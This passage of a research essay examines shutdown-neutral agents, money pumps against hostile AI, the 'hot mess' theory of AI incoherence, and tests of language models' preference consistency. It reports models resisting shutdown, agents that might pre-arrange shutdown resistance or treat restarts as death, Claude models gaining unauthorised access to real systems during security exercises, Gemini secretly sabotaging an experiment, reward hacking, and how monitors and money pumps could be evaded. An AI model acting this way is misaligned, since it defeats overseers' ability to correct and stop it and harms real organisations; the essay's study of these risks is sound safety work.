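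Thornley accepts this drawback but points out that the agent will at least let people shut it down, so they can retrain it to dislike theft and start it again. This answer is reasonable when people notice the bad behaviour and can undo the damage, but weaker if the first reckless act is irreversible, since the prospect of shutdown would not have deterred the agent.

Another problem arises when an agent can make arrangements before it learns some news. Suppose bad news would mean that it earns nothing more and shuts down late. Good news would mean that it could earn another $3 if it shuts down late, but will probably shut down early. The agent could build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only after good news. In Thornley's figures, this raises average earnings in runs that end late from $2.50 to $3.33, while average earnings in runs that end early stay at $2. A neutral agent would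 therefore build the robot if it cost little enough, even though it would not spend money to resist shutdown once the news had arrived. Thornley argues that such arrangements will be difficult and expensive, and that people can make them more so.

For similar reasons, neutral agents violate independence, and Gustafsson describes a money pump that exploits agents who do. Petersen's defence of preference gaps may not cover this case, since most of the results involving chance assume that an agent weights each outcome by its probability, and a neutral agent ignores how its choices change the probabilities of different run lengths. Thornley concedes that the threat of a pump might lead the agent to modify its own preferences and then resist shutdown. The reply is again that the agent would have to give something up to modify itself, and that an agent unwilling to give anything up for secrecy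 would probably do it openly enough for people to intervene.

### Whether agents need this protection

Thorstad also questions whether the shutdown theorems describe the situation that worries people, because in Thornley's theorem nobody has asked the agent to stop. A request to shut down might change what an agent wants, just as Thorstad's dog would prefer to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that respects people's wishes would also not be indifferent to defying the request, so it would violate the sixth assumption.

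This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. It is less damaging to the proposal, which Thornley intends as a safeguard in case training fails to make an agent care about people's wishes. Thorstad replies that an agent could be far from perfectly obedient and still care enough about people to heed an urgent warning of catastrophe. The safeguard's value therefore depends on how likely an agent is to be too indifferent to heed such a warning, and the theorem does not establish that likelihood.

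Thorstad raises a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. For each goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, they construct others that favour carrying on by swapping the value of being off with the value of some state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, most of its possible goals then favour resistance. Thorstad objects that training does shape behaviour in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

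Thornley's proposal also needs training to carry over in this way. Thornley expects neutrality to carry over more reliably than human values because it is a simple condition and trainers can easily observe how long a run lasted. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested that comparison.

The experimental evidence is also open to interpretation. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by clarifying the instructions, and Thorstad infers that much of it came from ambiguity. However,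 ambiguity alone does not obviously explain another of Schlatter's findings, noted by Benavoli and colleagues, that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which models are supposed to put first.

Benavoli and colleagues accept Thornley's theorems but propose a different remedy, in which an instruction to shut down takes absolute priority over the agent's other tasks. The agent would compare its options first by whether they obey the instruction, and would consider anything else only to break a tie. No amount of money saved on steel could then justify ignoring an order to stop. This means giving up continuity, the axiom under which a large enough gain can always make up for a small enough risk. Utilities that allow one consideration to be infinitely more important than another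 are called "non-Archimedean".

They want incomplete preferences for a different reason from Thornley's. Their AI assistant infers what a person wants from the person's choices. Someone who repeatedly chooses between two options they can't compare may vary their choice, and an assistant that assumes complete preferences will take that person for irrational. In their model, an assistant always stays under the supervision of a person it regards as rational, but might not defer to one who seems irrational. The gaps are therefore in the person's preferences, and the assistant needs to recognise them.

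Absolute priority handles the steel buyer's theft more directly than neutrality does, if someone tells the buyer to stop. But the rule would also have to cover attempts to prevent the instruction from being sent, because an agent that blocks an order hasn't disobeyed it. An agent that valued obedience infinitely might also spend any sum to reduce a one-in-a-billion chance of missing an order, like Gustafsson's agent that pays to remove ever smaller risks. Benavoli and colleagues say that the right preference about shutdown is hard to learn from data because it depends on what the person has asked for.

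### Deliberate gaps and accidental incoherence

Thornley's proposal does not support the general claim that incoherent agents are safer. Its preference gaps occur only between runs of different lengths. Under the fuller rule, the agent's preferences among runs of any one length satisfy all four axioms. Thornley also points out that if every real-world option leaves some chance of each run length, the agent's preferences will be complete over all the options it actually faces. The gaps matter during training, when the agent learns from them to ignore its effect on the timing of shutdown.

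Accidental incoherence is unlikely to have this effect. The steel buyer might have a preference gap between suppliers A and B, or cyclic preferences over A, B and C, and still prefer a contract with any of them to being switched off. It would then have the same reason as before to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button.

The June 2026 experiments include a small test of this. Before its special training, Llama-3.1-8B varied its run length, choosing the longer run about 79% of the time. Its neutrality score of 0.71 was close to those of the neural networks that Cullen and colleagues had trained to be neutral. But in 53% of problems, its most likely choice was to give something up to delay shutdown. It also sometimes chose a worse result when the run length was the same, so some of its variation was probably noise. The model's untrained randomness did not make it neutral about shutdown,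 though this is evidence from only one model.

Developers may also be able to train an agent for coherence while keeping its deliberate preference gaps, if they penalise inconsistency only in choices between runs of the same length. The penalty would then reinforce the preferences Thornley wants the agent to have.

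## The proposal to use money pumps against hostile AI

Accidental incoherence is unlikely to make an agent accept shutdown, but it might give people another way to weaken one that has turned against them. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that money pumps will work on any language model because of how it produces text, and that people could use them to take resources from a hostile AI.

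### From predicting words to choosing in cycles

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The system then either picks the most likely word (greedy choice) or picks one at random according to those probabilities (sampling). When the system works as an agent, it makes decisions by producing words, such as answering "A" to "Would you prefer A or B?" Goldstein argues that finding the most likely answer to such a question is a different task from finding the option with the highest expected value, and that a system designed for the first task will fail at the second.

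The argument assumes that an ideal model's probabilities are consistent with what sentences mean. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether a claim is true, it should give "no" the same probability when asked whether the claim is not true. The argument also assumes that the model stays uncertain, because the text it learned from contains conflicting answers and training penalises extreme predictions. Such a model will answer questions about preferences as if it had spread its probability over several rankings. Goldstein's example has four rankings, which the table applies to steel suppliers A, B and C.

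| Ranking | Probability | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B > C > A | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C > A > B | 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C > B > A | 0.2 | No | No | Yes |
| Probability of "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A greedy buyer picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. (Goldstein's text at one point gives 0.8 for the first comparison, but his table of rankings implies 0.6.) As in the voting paradox, the choices form a cycle although none of the four rankings contains one. Goldstein assumes that the buyer would make the same choices if each switch carried a small fee. If so, a broker can lead the buyer around the cycle repeatedly.

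Beliefs can be incoherent in the same way. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a forecast that gives a shipment a 30% chance of arriving this week and a 40% chance of arriving next week. It assigns 0.3 to a forecast of 10% and 20%, and 0.3 to a forecast of 20% and 10%. If someone asks about each week separately, the model's most likely answers are 30% and 40%, which add up to 70%. If someone asks about the two weeks together, its most likely answer is 30%, because two of the forecasts give that total and their combined probability is 0.6.

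In Goldstein's betting game, a winning ticket pays $100. This model would buy tickets on the two weeks for $30 and $40, sell a ticket on the whole fortnight for $30, and lose $40 whatever happened. A person with the same uncertainty would average the forecasts and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent because the first two add up to the third.

### How strong a cycle can be

No ranking can put A over B, B over C, and C over A, so each one satisfies at most two of the three comparisons. The three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, which means they can't all exceed two thirds. In Goldstein's example they add up to 1.8. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, give an equivalent condition that any mixture of consistent rankings must meet:

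P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This limit matters when the buyer samples its answers. If it draws each answer independently, the chance that it accepts three offers in a row and completes the cycle is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Even the strongest mixture would raise this only to about 0.3. But the broker can repeat any offer the buyer refuses. Each offer has a 60% chance of being accepted, so a full cycle takes five offers on average and earns the broker $3 if each swap costs $1.

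A broker who can repeat offers doesn't need the agent's preferences to form a cycle. An agent that prefers A to B 90% of the time will sometimes pay to swap A for B, and will then usually pay to swap back. If each swap costs $1 and the fee doesn't affect the agent's answers, the broker needs about eleven offers on average to collect $2. Goldstein notes that sampling makes a model exploitable as soon as two rankings each have some probability. He describes this as a failure of transitivity, but two rankings that differ only in the order of B and C can't produce a three-way cycle, so the broker profits from the agent's changes of mind instead.

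A model that chooses greedily cycles under narrower conditions. If one ranking has more than half the probability, a greedy model follows that ranking in every comparison and never cycles. If we drew the probabilities of the six possible rankings at random, with every combination equally likely, a greedy model would cycle in one case in sixteen. Goldstein accepts that the extent of the problem depends on how far a model's rankings disagree.

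Evidence is divided on whether models mix rankings. Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often predict choices better than a single noisy ranking. But in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found that only 13 of 60 sets of moral choices fitted a mixture, while 36 fitted a single ranking.

### The safety proposal

Goldstein imagines that by 2040 language models outperform people at every task, control large amounts of resources throughout the economy, and begin to pursue goals that conflict with humanity's. People could then repeatedly offer these AIs the same series of choices, which would leave them with less each time. He thinks that knowing about the weakness would not protect the AIs, at least at first, because they would still act on their word probabilities.

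He also suggests that short conversations may be safer. As a conversation goes on, a model's preferences could settle into a consistent pattern that no broker can exploit. He cites as a precedent Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. Sydney threatened users in long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations and adding a button to start a new one. However, Sydney seems to have become less stable as conversations grew longer, so the case supports short conversations for a different reason.

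Another possible risk of long conversations is that an agent will resist being restarted. If the underlying model were the real agent and had stable preferences, it would have little reason to resist, since the next conversation would serve the same goals. But if the agent existed only within one conversation, its successor would run on the same model without the earlier answers, and so might want different things. Goldstein suggests that such an agent may treat a restart as a form of death and resist it.

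### Whether the architecture forces cycles

Goldstein believes that larger models will have the same problem because it comes from next-word prediction itself. A result from July 2026 casts doubt on this. A model first gives each possible answer *i* a score, *uᵢ*, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / [exp(u₁/τ) + exp(u₂/τ) + …]

The temperature τ controls how random the answers are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that, for an answer one token (a word or part of a word) long, this rule is equivalent to adding independent noise to each score and choosing the answer with the highest total. Economists have modeled human choice the same way since the 1970s, with utilities as the scores.

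If each supplier keeps the same score whatever the buyer compares it with, greedy choice cannot cycle. A buyer who chooses A over B and B over C must score A above B and B above C, so A also scores above C and the buyer will not choose C over A.

An agent that samples its choices using fixed scores can occasionally complete a cycle by chance, but it can't choose A over B, B over C and C over A more than half the time in each pairing. At a temperature of 1, an option that wins 60% of the time has a score about 0.41 higher than its rival's. If A beats B and B beats C at that rate, A's score is about 0.81 higher than C's, so A beats C 69% of the time. C then beats A 31% of the time, compared with 60% in Goldstein's example, and the chance of completing the cycle in three offers falls from 0.216 to about 0.11.

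The theorem does not refute Goldstein's example, because a model's scores depend on the whole question and the three comparisons are three different questions. The model could score A above B in the first, B above C in the second, and C above A in the third. The architecture allows both this cycle and fixed utilities, so it guarantees neither cycles nor consistency.

Goldstein argues that word probabilities can't serve as expected values, partly because the probability of "A or B" is a sum while its expected value is an average. But in the random-utility model, the utilities are the scores that produce the probabilities, and those scores don't have to add like probabilities. In a footnote, he mentions that models may be "Boltzmann rational", meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value, and leaves this for others to explore. A model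 whose scores tracked expected value would choose this way.

Experiments can test whether scores stay fixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. The models saw every pair twice with the labels swapped, so any preference for a label could be cancelled out. When the first two comparisons implied the result of a third, the third matched at least 95.7% of the time for eleven of the models and 85.7% of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku. In the seven models with public weights, a simple formula that subtracts a risk penalty from the expected return explained 89% to 98% of the variation in score gaps.

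The same work trained Llama 3.1 8B to apply a chosen penalty for risk, and the model's later choices closely matched that penalty. This counts against Goldstein's conclusion that nothing like a language model can become an expected-utility maximiser, although portfolios described by two numbers are an easy case.

A broker who writes the questions might also profit from two effects in the results. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put nearly all their probability on one of the two labels. Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also changed the odds between the original two. These effects can reverse a choice when the options are almost equally good. The profit per trade would probably be small, since a nearly indifferent agent has little reason to pay for a switch.

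### When the agent remembers its answers

Goldstein grants that a model that can see its earlier answers may choose consistently. Suppose the buyer in his example starts with C and treats each answer it gives as settled. It accepts B with a probability of 0.6, and accepting rules out the two rankings that put C above B. A > B > C now has a probability of two thirds, so the buyer will probably accept A next. If it does, A > B > C is the only ranking left, and the buyer refuses to swap A for C. The pump stops after the buyer has paid for two changes it wanted.

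Goldstein therefore distinguishes between the agent of the model, whose choices come from many separate conversations, and the agent of the context, which lasts for a single conversation. The agent of the model may be incoherent even if every agent of the context is coherent. If the real agent is tied to a single conversation, as Chalmers holds, a broker who makes each trade in a new conversation exploits no single agent. But the account these agents share still loses money, which is the aim of the safety proposal.

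Seeing earlier answers does not always make a model's choices more coherent. Song and colleagues tested this on twelve open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models chose between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. They answered every question both without history and with a record of their ten most recent choices. Each model faced 30 combinations of gambles and question formats, and it passed a combination if its majority choices among the five gambles were fully transitive. The average number of passes fell from 22.67 without the record to 11.06 with it, and every model did worse.

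Song and colleagues also found that models often failed to repeat a choice when the same pair came up again immediately in the opposite order. These were small models that answered without reasoning first, and four of them were base models, which have had no training in following instructions. The experiment does not contradict Goldstein's concession, which concerns very powerful models, but it does show that a record of past choices doesn't make a model consistent unless the model can use it.

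*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes agents that store earlier interactions and use them in later decisions. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) gives the example of Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model has no memory between sessions, so the surrounding software adds a description of Ada's values and relevant memories to each request. A broker who opens a new conversation with such an agent can't assume that it has forgotten the last trade.

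Such memories have gaps. The software might fail to retrieve the relevant trade, and a written note holds less than the original conversation. Beckmann and Butlin point out that within a conversation a model reuses the results of its earlier internal processing as well as the text. Agents may also keep separate memories. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system in which personal agents running at the same time share none of their memory. If several such agents could trade from one company account, a broker could offer each swap to a different agent. Memory therefore protects a single persistent agent much better than a group whose members keep separate records.

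### Whether a hostile agent would accept the trades

The weakest part of the proposal is the claim that an AI's knowledge of the pump would make no difference. A model's probabilities depend on its training and on everything in its context. If an agent's notes include a warning that people are trying to drain its funds through repeated swaps, its most likely reply to the next offer may well be "no". A model that works by predicting words can still predict a refusal. In Goldstein's example, the model is asked to pick one of two options, but a hostile agent could ignore the question.

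An agent could also use a separate program, rather than the model, to decide whether to refuse a trade. An engineer can program an agent to refuse a whole class of offers, and an AI that outperformed people at every task could easily write a short program to block circular swaps, whatever the model's output. Goldstein's argument is about a model's outputs, so it doesn't show that a system containing the model must be exploitable.

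Even if an AI kept accepting swaps, a money pump might take a long time to exhaust its funds. An AI with $1 million that paid $1 per swap would have to accept a million offers. If it accepted 60% of offers, the broker would have to make nearly 1.7 million, and the AI might be earning money in the meantime. Larger fees would speed this up but could also change which swaps the AI accepts. At a temperature of 1, a 0.6 probability of accepting means that the new option scores only 0.41 higher than the current one. A greedy agent, which always picks the higher-scoring option, would therefore refuse a swap if the fee lowered the new option's score by more than 0.41.

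A hostile agent would presumably care a great deal about some things, such as computing power or its own survival. Faced repeatedly with a given choice about these, it would probably pick the same option almost every time, so its choices would be unlikely to form a cycle. The pump would work best on choices the agent cared little about, where it would also have the least reason to pay.

People who had a copy of the model could privately try millions of offers on it and use only the ones that worked, provided that the hostile agent's memories had not changed its answers. A money pump would also work better against an agent that had to respond to offers, such as one that a company still controlled but no longer trusted. But the company could cut off that agent's access to money directly. The pump would help only against an agent that still accepted people's offers but whose resources they could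 not seize, and that combination seems unlikely.

### Who else could use the pump

The pump works the same way regardless of who the broker is or what the agent wants. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* warns that a counterparty could use a cycle to extract wealth from the person or company a model acts for. Agents that serve people are in some ways easier targets than a hostile AI. A purchasing agent can't ignore its suppliers, because answering their offers is its job. If the agent ran on a model with public weights, a dishonest supplier could search for cycles beforehand on its own computers. A hostile AI could do the same, and if it ran on the same model as its victims, it could use its own answers to help predict theirs.

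Keeping conversations short, as Goldstein suggests for safety, would expose the agent's owner to more loss, because a purchasing agent that forgot every conversation would let the supplier start over each time. How much opponents can take in practice depends on the agent and the market, but the owner bears that risk from the first day of use, whether or not any AI ever becomes hostile.

A developer might try to keep the weakness private by training a model to choose in cycles only among a few secret options. Goldstein does not propose this, and it would be closer to a hidden password than to general incoherence. The cycles he describes appear in a model's ordinary answers, so anyone who can ask the model enough questions can find them. Developers also don't know in advance which agents will become hostile, so they would have to leave the cycles in all of them. That would expose their customers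 to fraud, and a capable hostile agent could still escape the defence by refusing to trade.

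## Whether unsystematic failures are less dangerous than systematic ones

Goldstein proposed money pumps as a defence against AIs that pursue the wrong goal effectively. Some researchers instead expect capable AIs to fail by acting erratically, without pursuing any stable goal. If they are right, people should worry more about accidents and less about an AI that patiently works against them.

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made this case in the 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Fears of catastrophe usually assume that a superintelligent AI would also be "supercoherent", meaning it would pursue one well-defined goal more consistently than any human or institution does. But humans, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, change their goals and undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein therefore proposed that agents become less coherent as they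 become more intelligent.

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein surveyed researchers in neuroscience and machine learning. Four volunteers drew up a list of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then sorted the list by intelligence, and six different people sorted it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent.

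The survey measured opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several things: whether a single utility function explains the entity's behaviour, whether its goals are consistent, and whether it undermines itself. People may also see incoherence when they don't understand a plan. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand fewer of the crow's actions.

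Even if the theory is true, more intelligent agents could be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% coherently has an effectiveness of 30.

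### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with a measurement. Their team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the target and the model's average answer. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. The variance share of error is the variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when every run makes the same mistake, to 1, when the mistakes average out to the right answer.

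Suppose a factory needs 10 tonnes of steel a week. One buyer always orders 14 tonnes, and another orders 6 or 14 tonnes equally often.

| | Always orders 14 | Orders 6 or 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Average order | 14 | 10 |
| Bias² | 16 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 16 |
| Mean squared error | 16 | 16 |
| Variance share | 0 | 1 |

Which buyer does more harm depends on the factory. Over 100 weeks, the buyer who consistently orders too much leaves it with 400 tonnes of extra steel. The buyer who sometimes orders too much and sometimes too little typically leaves it within about 40 tonnes of what it needed, because the surpluses and shortfalls mostly cancel. But if the factory can't store steel and has to stop work whenever it runs short, the second buyer will stop production about every other week, while the first never will.

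For programming tasks, the target is code that passes every unit test (an automatic check on one part of a program). If a model's code passes a given test in a fraction *p* of runs, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Variance's share of the error is therefore *p*, the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test that an earlier attempt failed. Running the model again will usually fix a failure when the share is 0.9, but the failure will usually recur when it is 0.1.

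For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure uses the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and the bias term is the error of a consensus formed by averaging the log probabilities across runs. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one run assigns the right answer 90% while another assigns it 10%. The average error is 1.20 and the consensus is 50%, with an error of 0.69. The remaining 0.51 is variance, so variance's share of the error is 0.42. If the two probabilities were 99% and 1%, the share would be 0.70. Because the share depends on the model's confidence, a figure for multiple-choice questions isn't directly comparable with one for programming.

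### Longer runs and larger models

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and now several generations old. The models answered questions about science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and said how they would respond to situations such as being switched off. The researchers generally ran each task at least 30 times.

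The researchers' most robust finding is that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held for every model and type of task. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time they asked it about being disconnected.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared runs of the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question had a much higher variance share than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the share for every model except Sonnet 4, so extra reasoning may not be the cause. An unusually long run may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning had already gone wrong.

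Averaging several answers also helps, because it divides the variance by the number of independent answers and leaves the bias unchanged. The team confirmed this by averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Averaging works for a forecast or a multiple-choice question, but it can't correct a payment that an agent has already sent.

The results on model size are mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones had a lower variance share on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger ones came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so the variance share rose.

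A published critique, *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the results on size lean the other way. It notes that for Google's Gemma 3 models, the unsystematic share of error fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main comparisons show a clear rise with intelligence. But those two are the 2023 survey and the exercise with the mathematical function. Nobody has shown that greater size makes ordinary language models' errors more or less systematic overall.

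The variance share can also rise when a model's answers become less erratic. If a small model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, its variance share is 0.2. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3 would have a share of 0.75, although its answers vary less and its total error is much smaller.

### What a high variance share can hide

Hägele and colleagues first called their measure "incoherence", which, according to the critique, invites readers to confuse the measure with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1, although it is hardly ever wrong. A broken model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would score 0. A member of the research team agreed in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results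 imply for safety. The team later changed the term to "error-incoherence" and revised its summary.

The same comment acknowledged that the team had not studied whether the errors within a single run are consistent. This matters because an agent can be unpredictable at the start of a task and consistent afterwards. If a hundred copies of the steel buyer each picked a different way to defraud the company on the first day and stuck to it for a year, their behavior would vary greatly from copy to copy, but each copy would be committing fraud systematically.

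Another objection in the critique is that the paper assumes away AIs that hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such an AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. That is true only if researchers measure the outcome the AI cares about. Suppose the factory needs 10 tonnes, and a dishonest buyer can either order 6 and pocket the price of the missing 4, or order 14 and secretly resell the extra 4. If both schemes bring in the same amount, the buyer is indifferent between them and may choose by coin flip. Its preferences can satisfy all four axioms of expected utility, yet the variance share of its orders is 1, so someone who looked only at the tonnage would mistake the theft for carelessness.

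The original steel buyer, with its cyclic preferences, has the opposite profile. It always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If its owner ranks the suppliers A, B, C, only the last choice is wrong, and the buyer makes it every time, so the variance share of its errors is 0. Researchers therefore have to test the preference axioms separately.

Another criticism is that the measure lumps together failures with different causes. A model may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look up something it needed to know, or resolve a conflict between two instructions badly. All three can vary from run to run, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them, even though repeating the instruction should help only with the first.

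Sohl-Dickstein's best reply is that if an AI's errors are mostly variance, any unwanted goal it pursues is less likely to stay the same over time or across copies. This is an advantage because thousands of copies that make unrelated mistakes can't easily combine to do something that needs sustained cooperation, whereas a systematic fault affects all of them at once. But a single mistake by one copy can cause some disasters. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

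They also make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. If training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more reliably, and this kind of bias could come to dominate the model's errors. They believe their own tasks had no serious problem of this sort. They therefore recommend more work on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score it.

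### Four incidents during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that bear on this question. In each one, a Claude model was assigned to break into a fictional target in a cybersecurity exercise. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected, and it gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

In some respects these were the kind of accidents the hot mess theory predicts. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal anything. One model tried to abandon the exercise after it became impossible, and when that failed, it tried seven more times.

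Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often referred to the real internet as a simulation. It later concluded that the incidents showed two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that would have given them a reason to stop. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the exercise even when this could cause harm. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own models, and the evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently.

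The configuration error can't be the whole explanation. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The models' actions were not erratic either. In each run, the model actively worked on a single objective for about 10 to 34 hours. In all four runs of one incident, the model mistook the same real company for its fictional target. In another incident, the model stopped its attack after recognising that a company was real. When Anthropic replayed events from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The model usually carried on, so the good outcome in that case was probably due to variation between runs.

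Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action. If we treat the runs as repeats of one task, we can use the same calculation as for unit tests, and the variance share equals the fraction of runs without such an action.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Variance share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 0.18 |
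| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 0.69 |

The model with the lowest share did harm most often, so a low share isn't reassuring. But the higher shares of the two newer models aren't evidence that their failures were aimless, because with a yes-or-no outcome, the share only restates how often a model avoided harm. The percentages should also be read cautiously, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was simulated.

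Inconsistency also made Mythos 5 harder to correct. Anthropic replayed parts of the original incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The behaviour was not easy to detect, even though the model did not conceal it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

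We can't estimate what proportion of AI failures are systematic from seven runs that were discovered because they went badly wrong. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But the incidents show that a serious failure can be purposeful and repeatable without any hidden goal. They most resemble the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for badly specified training. Anthropic found no single root cause, though it suspects that reward hacking during training explains much of the difference between its models in related tests.

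Models can also work against their instructions systematically. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an AI research assistant objected to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs combined. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

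Systematic failures are at least easier for developers to reproduce. Anthropic could replay the incidents, turn them into tests and compare ways of training the behaviour away. Its earlier tests had missed the problem because none combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed evidence about whether the situation was real. Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence to be the easier problem to notice because it would be obvious at every stage of development, which is plausible for a model that fails often but not for one that fails rarely and at random. If a model does something disastrous in one run in a thousand, a hundred test runs have a 90% chance of missing it, and a million runs in ordinary use will produce it about a thousand times.

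## How consistent language models' choices are

To test whether a model's preferences form cycles, which the variance share of error can't show, researchers ask it thousands of questions about which of two options it prefers and look for contradictions among the answers. Their results seem to conflict. In early 2025, one team found almost no cycles in the largest models, but later teams found that newer models still contradicted themselves often. This is partly because the studies' designs detect different kinds of inconsistency.

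### What a forced choice can reveal

Most of these tests allow only two answers, A or B, so an even split between two suppliers may reflect indifference, a preference gap or noise. The steel buyer may also be picking whichever supplier is listed first, which produces an even split if testers list each supplier first in half of the trials.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, when choosing between $3,000 and a car, answered "A" whichever option had that label. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In support, they show that a single set of utilities predicts models' choices better if such answers count as a 50–50 split.

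Both findings fit a preference gap equally well, because an agent with a gap between $3,000 and a car would also take the money if the sum rose far enough. The example uses only large changes, so it can't separate the two explanations, but a small improvement would. If GPT-4o always chose $3,100 over $3,000 but still answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,100 and the car, it would have a gap.

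Testers therefore can't detect gaps from forced choices unless they also vary the options. If they improve an option in small steps, an indifferent agent should soon choose it reliably, while an agent with a gap should stay divided for longer. Neither should choose an option less often because it has improved. If the buyer prefers A at a 1% discount to A at full price, but picks discounted A over B less often than it picks full-price A over B, neither indifference nor a gap explains its choices.

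Random choice creates a different problem, because it can look like a cycle. Suppose the buyer ranks A above B and B above C, but follows each of those preferences only 55% of the time. Under the usual statistical model, it would then choose A over C 60% of the time. If testers asked about each pair once, the three answers would form a cycle about 24% of the time, compared with 25% for a buyer that tossed a coin for every answer.

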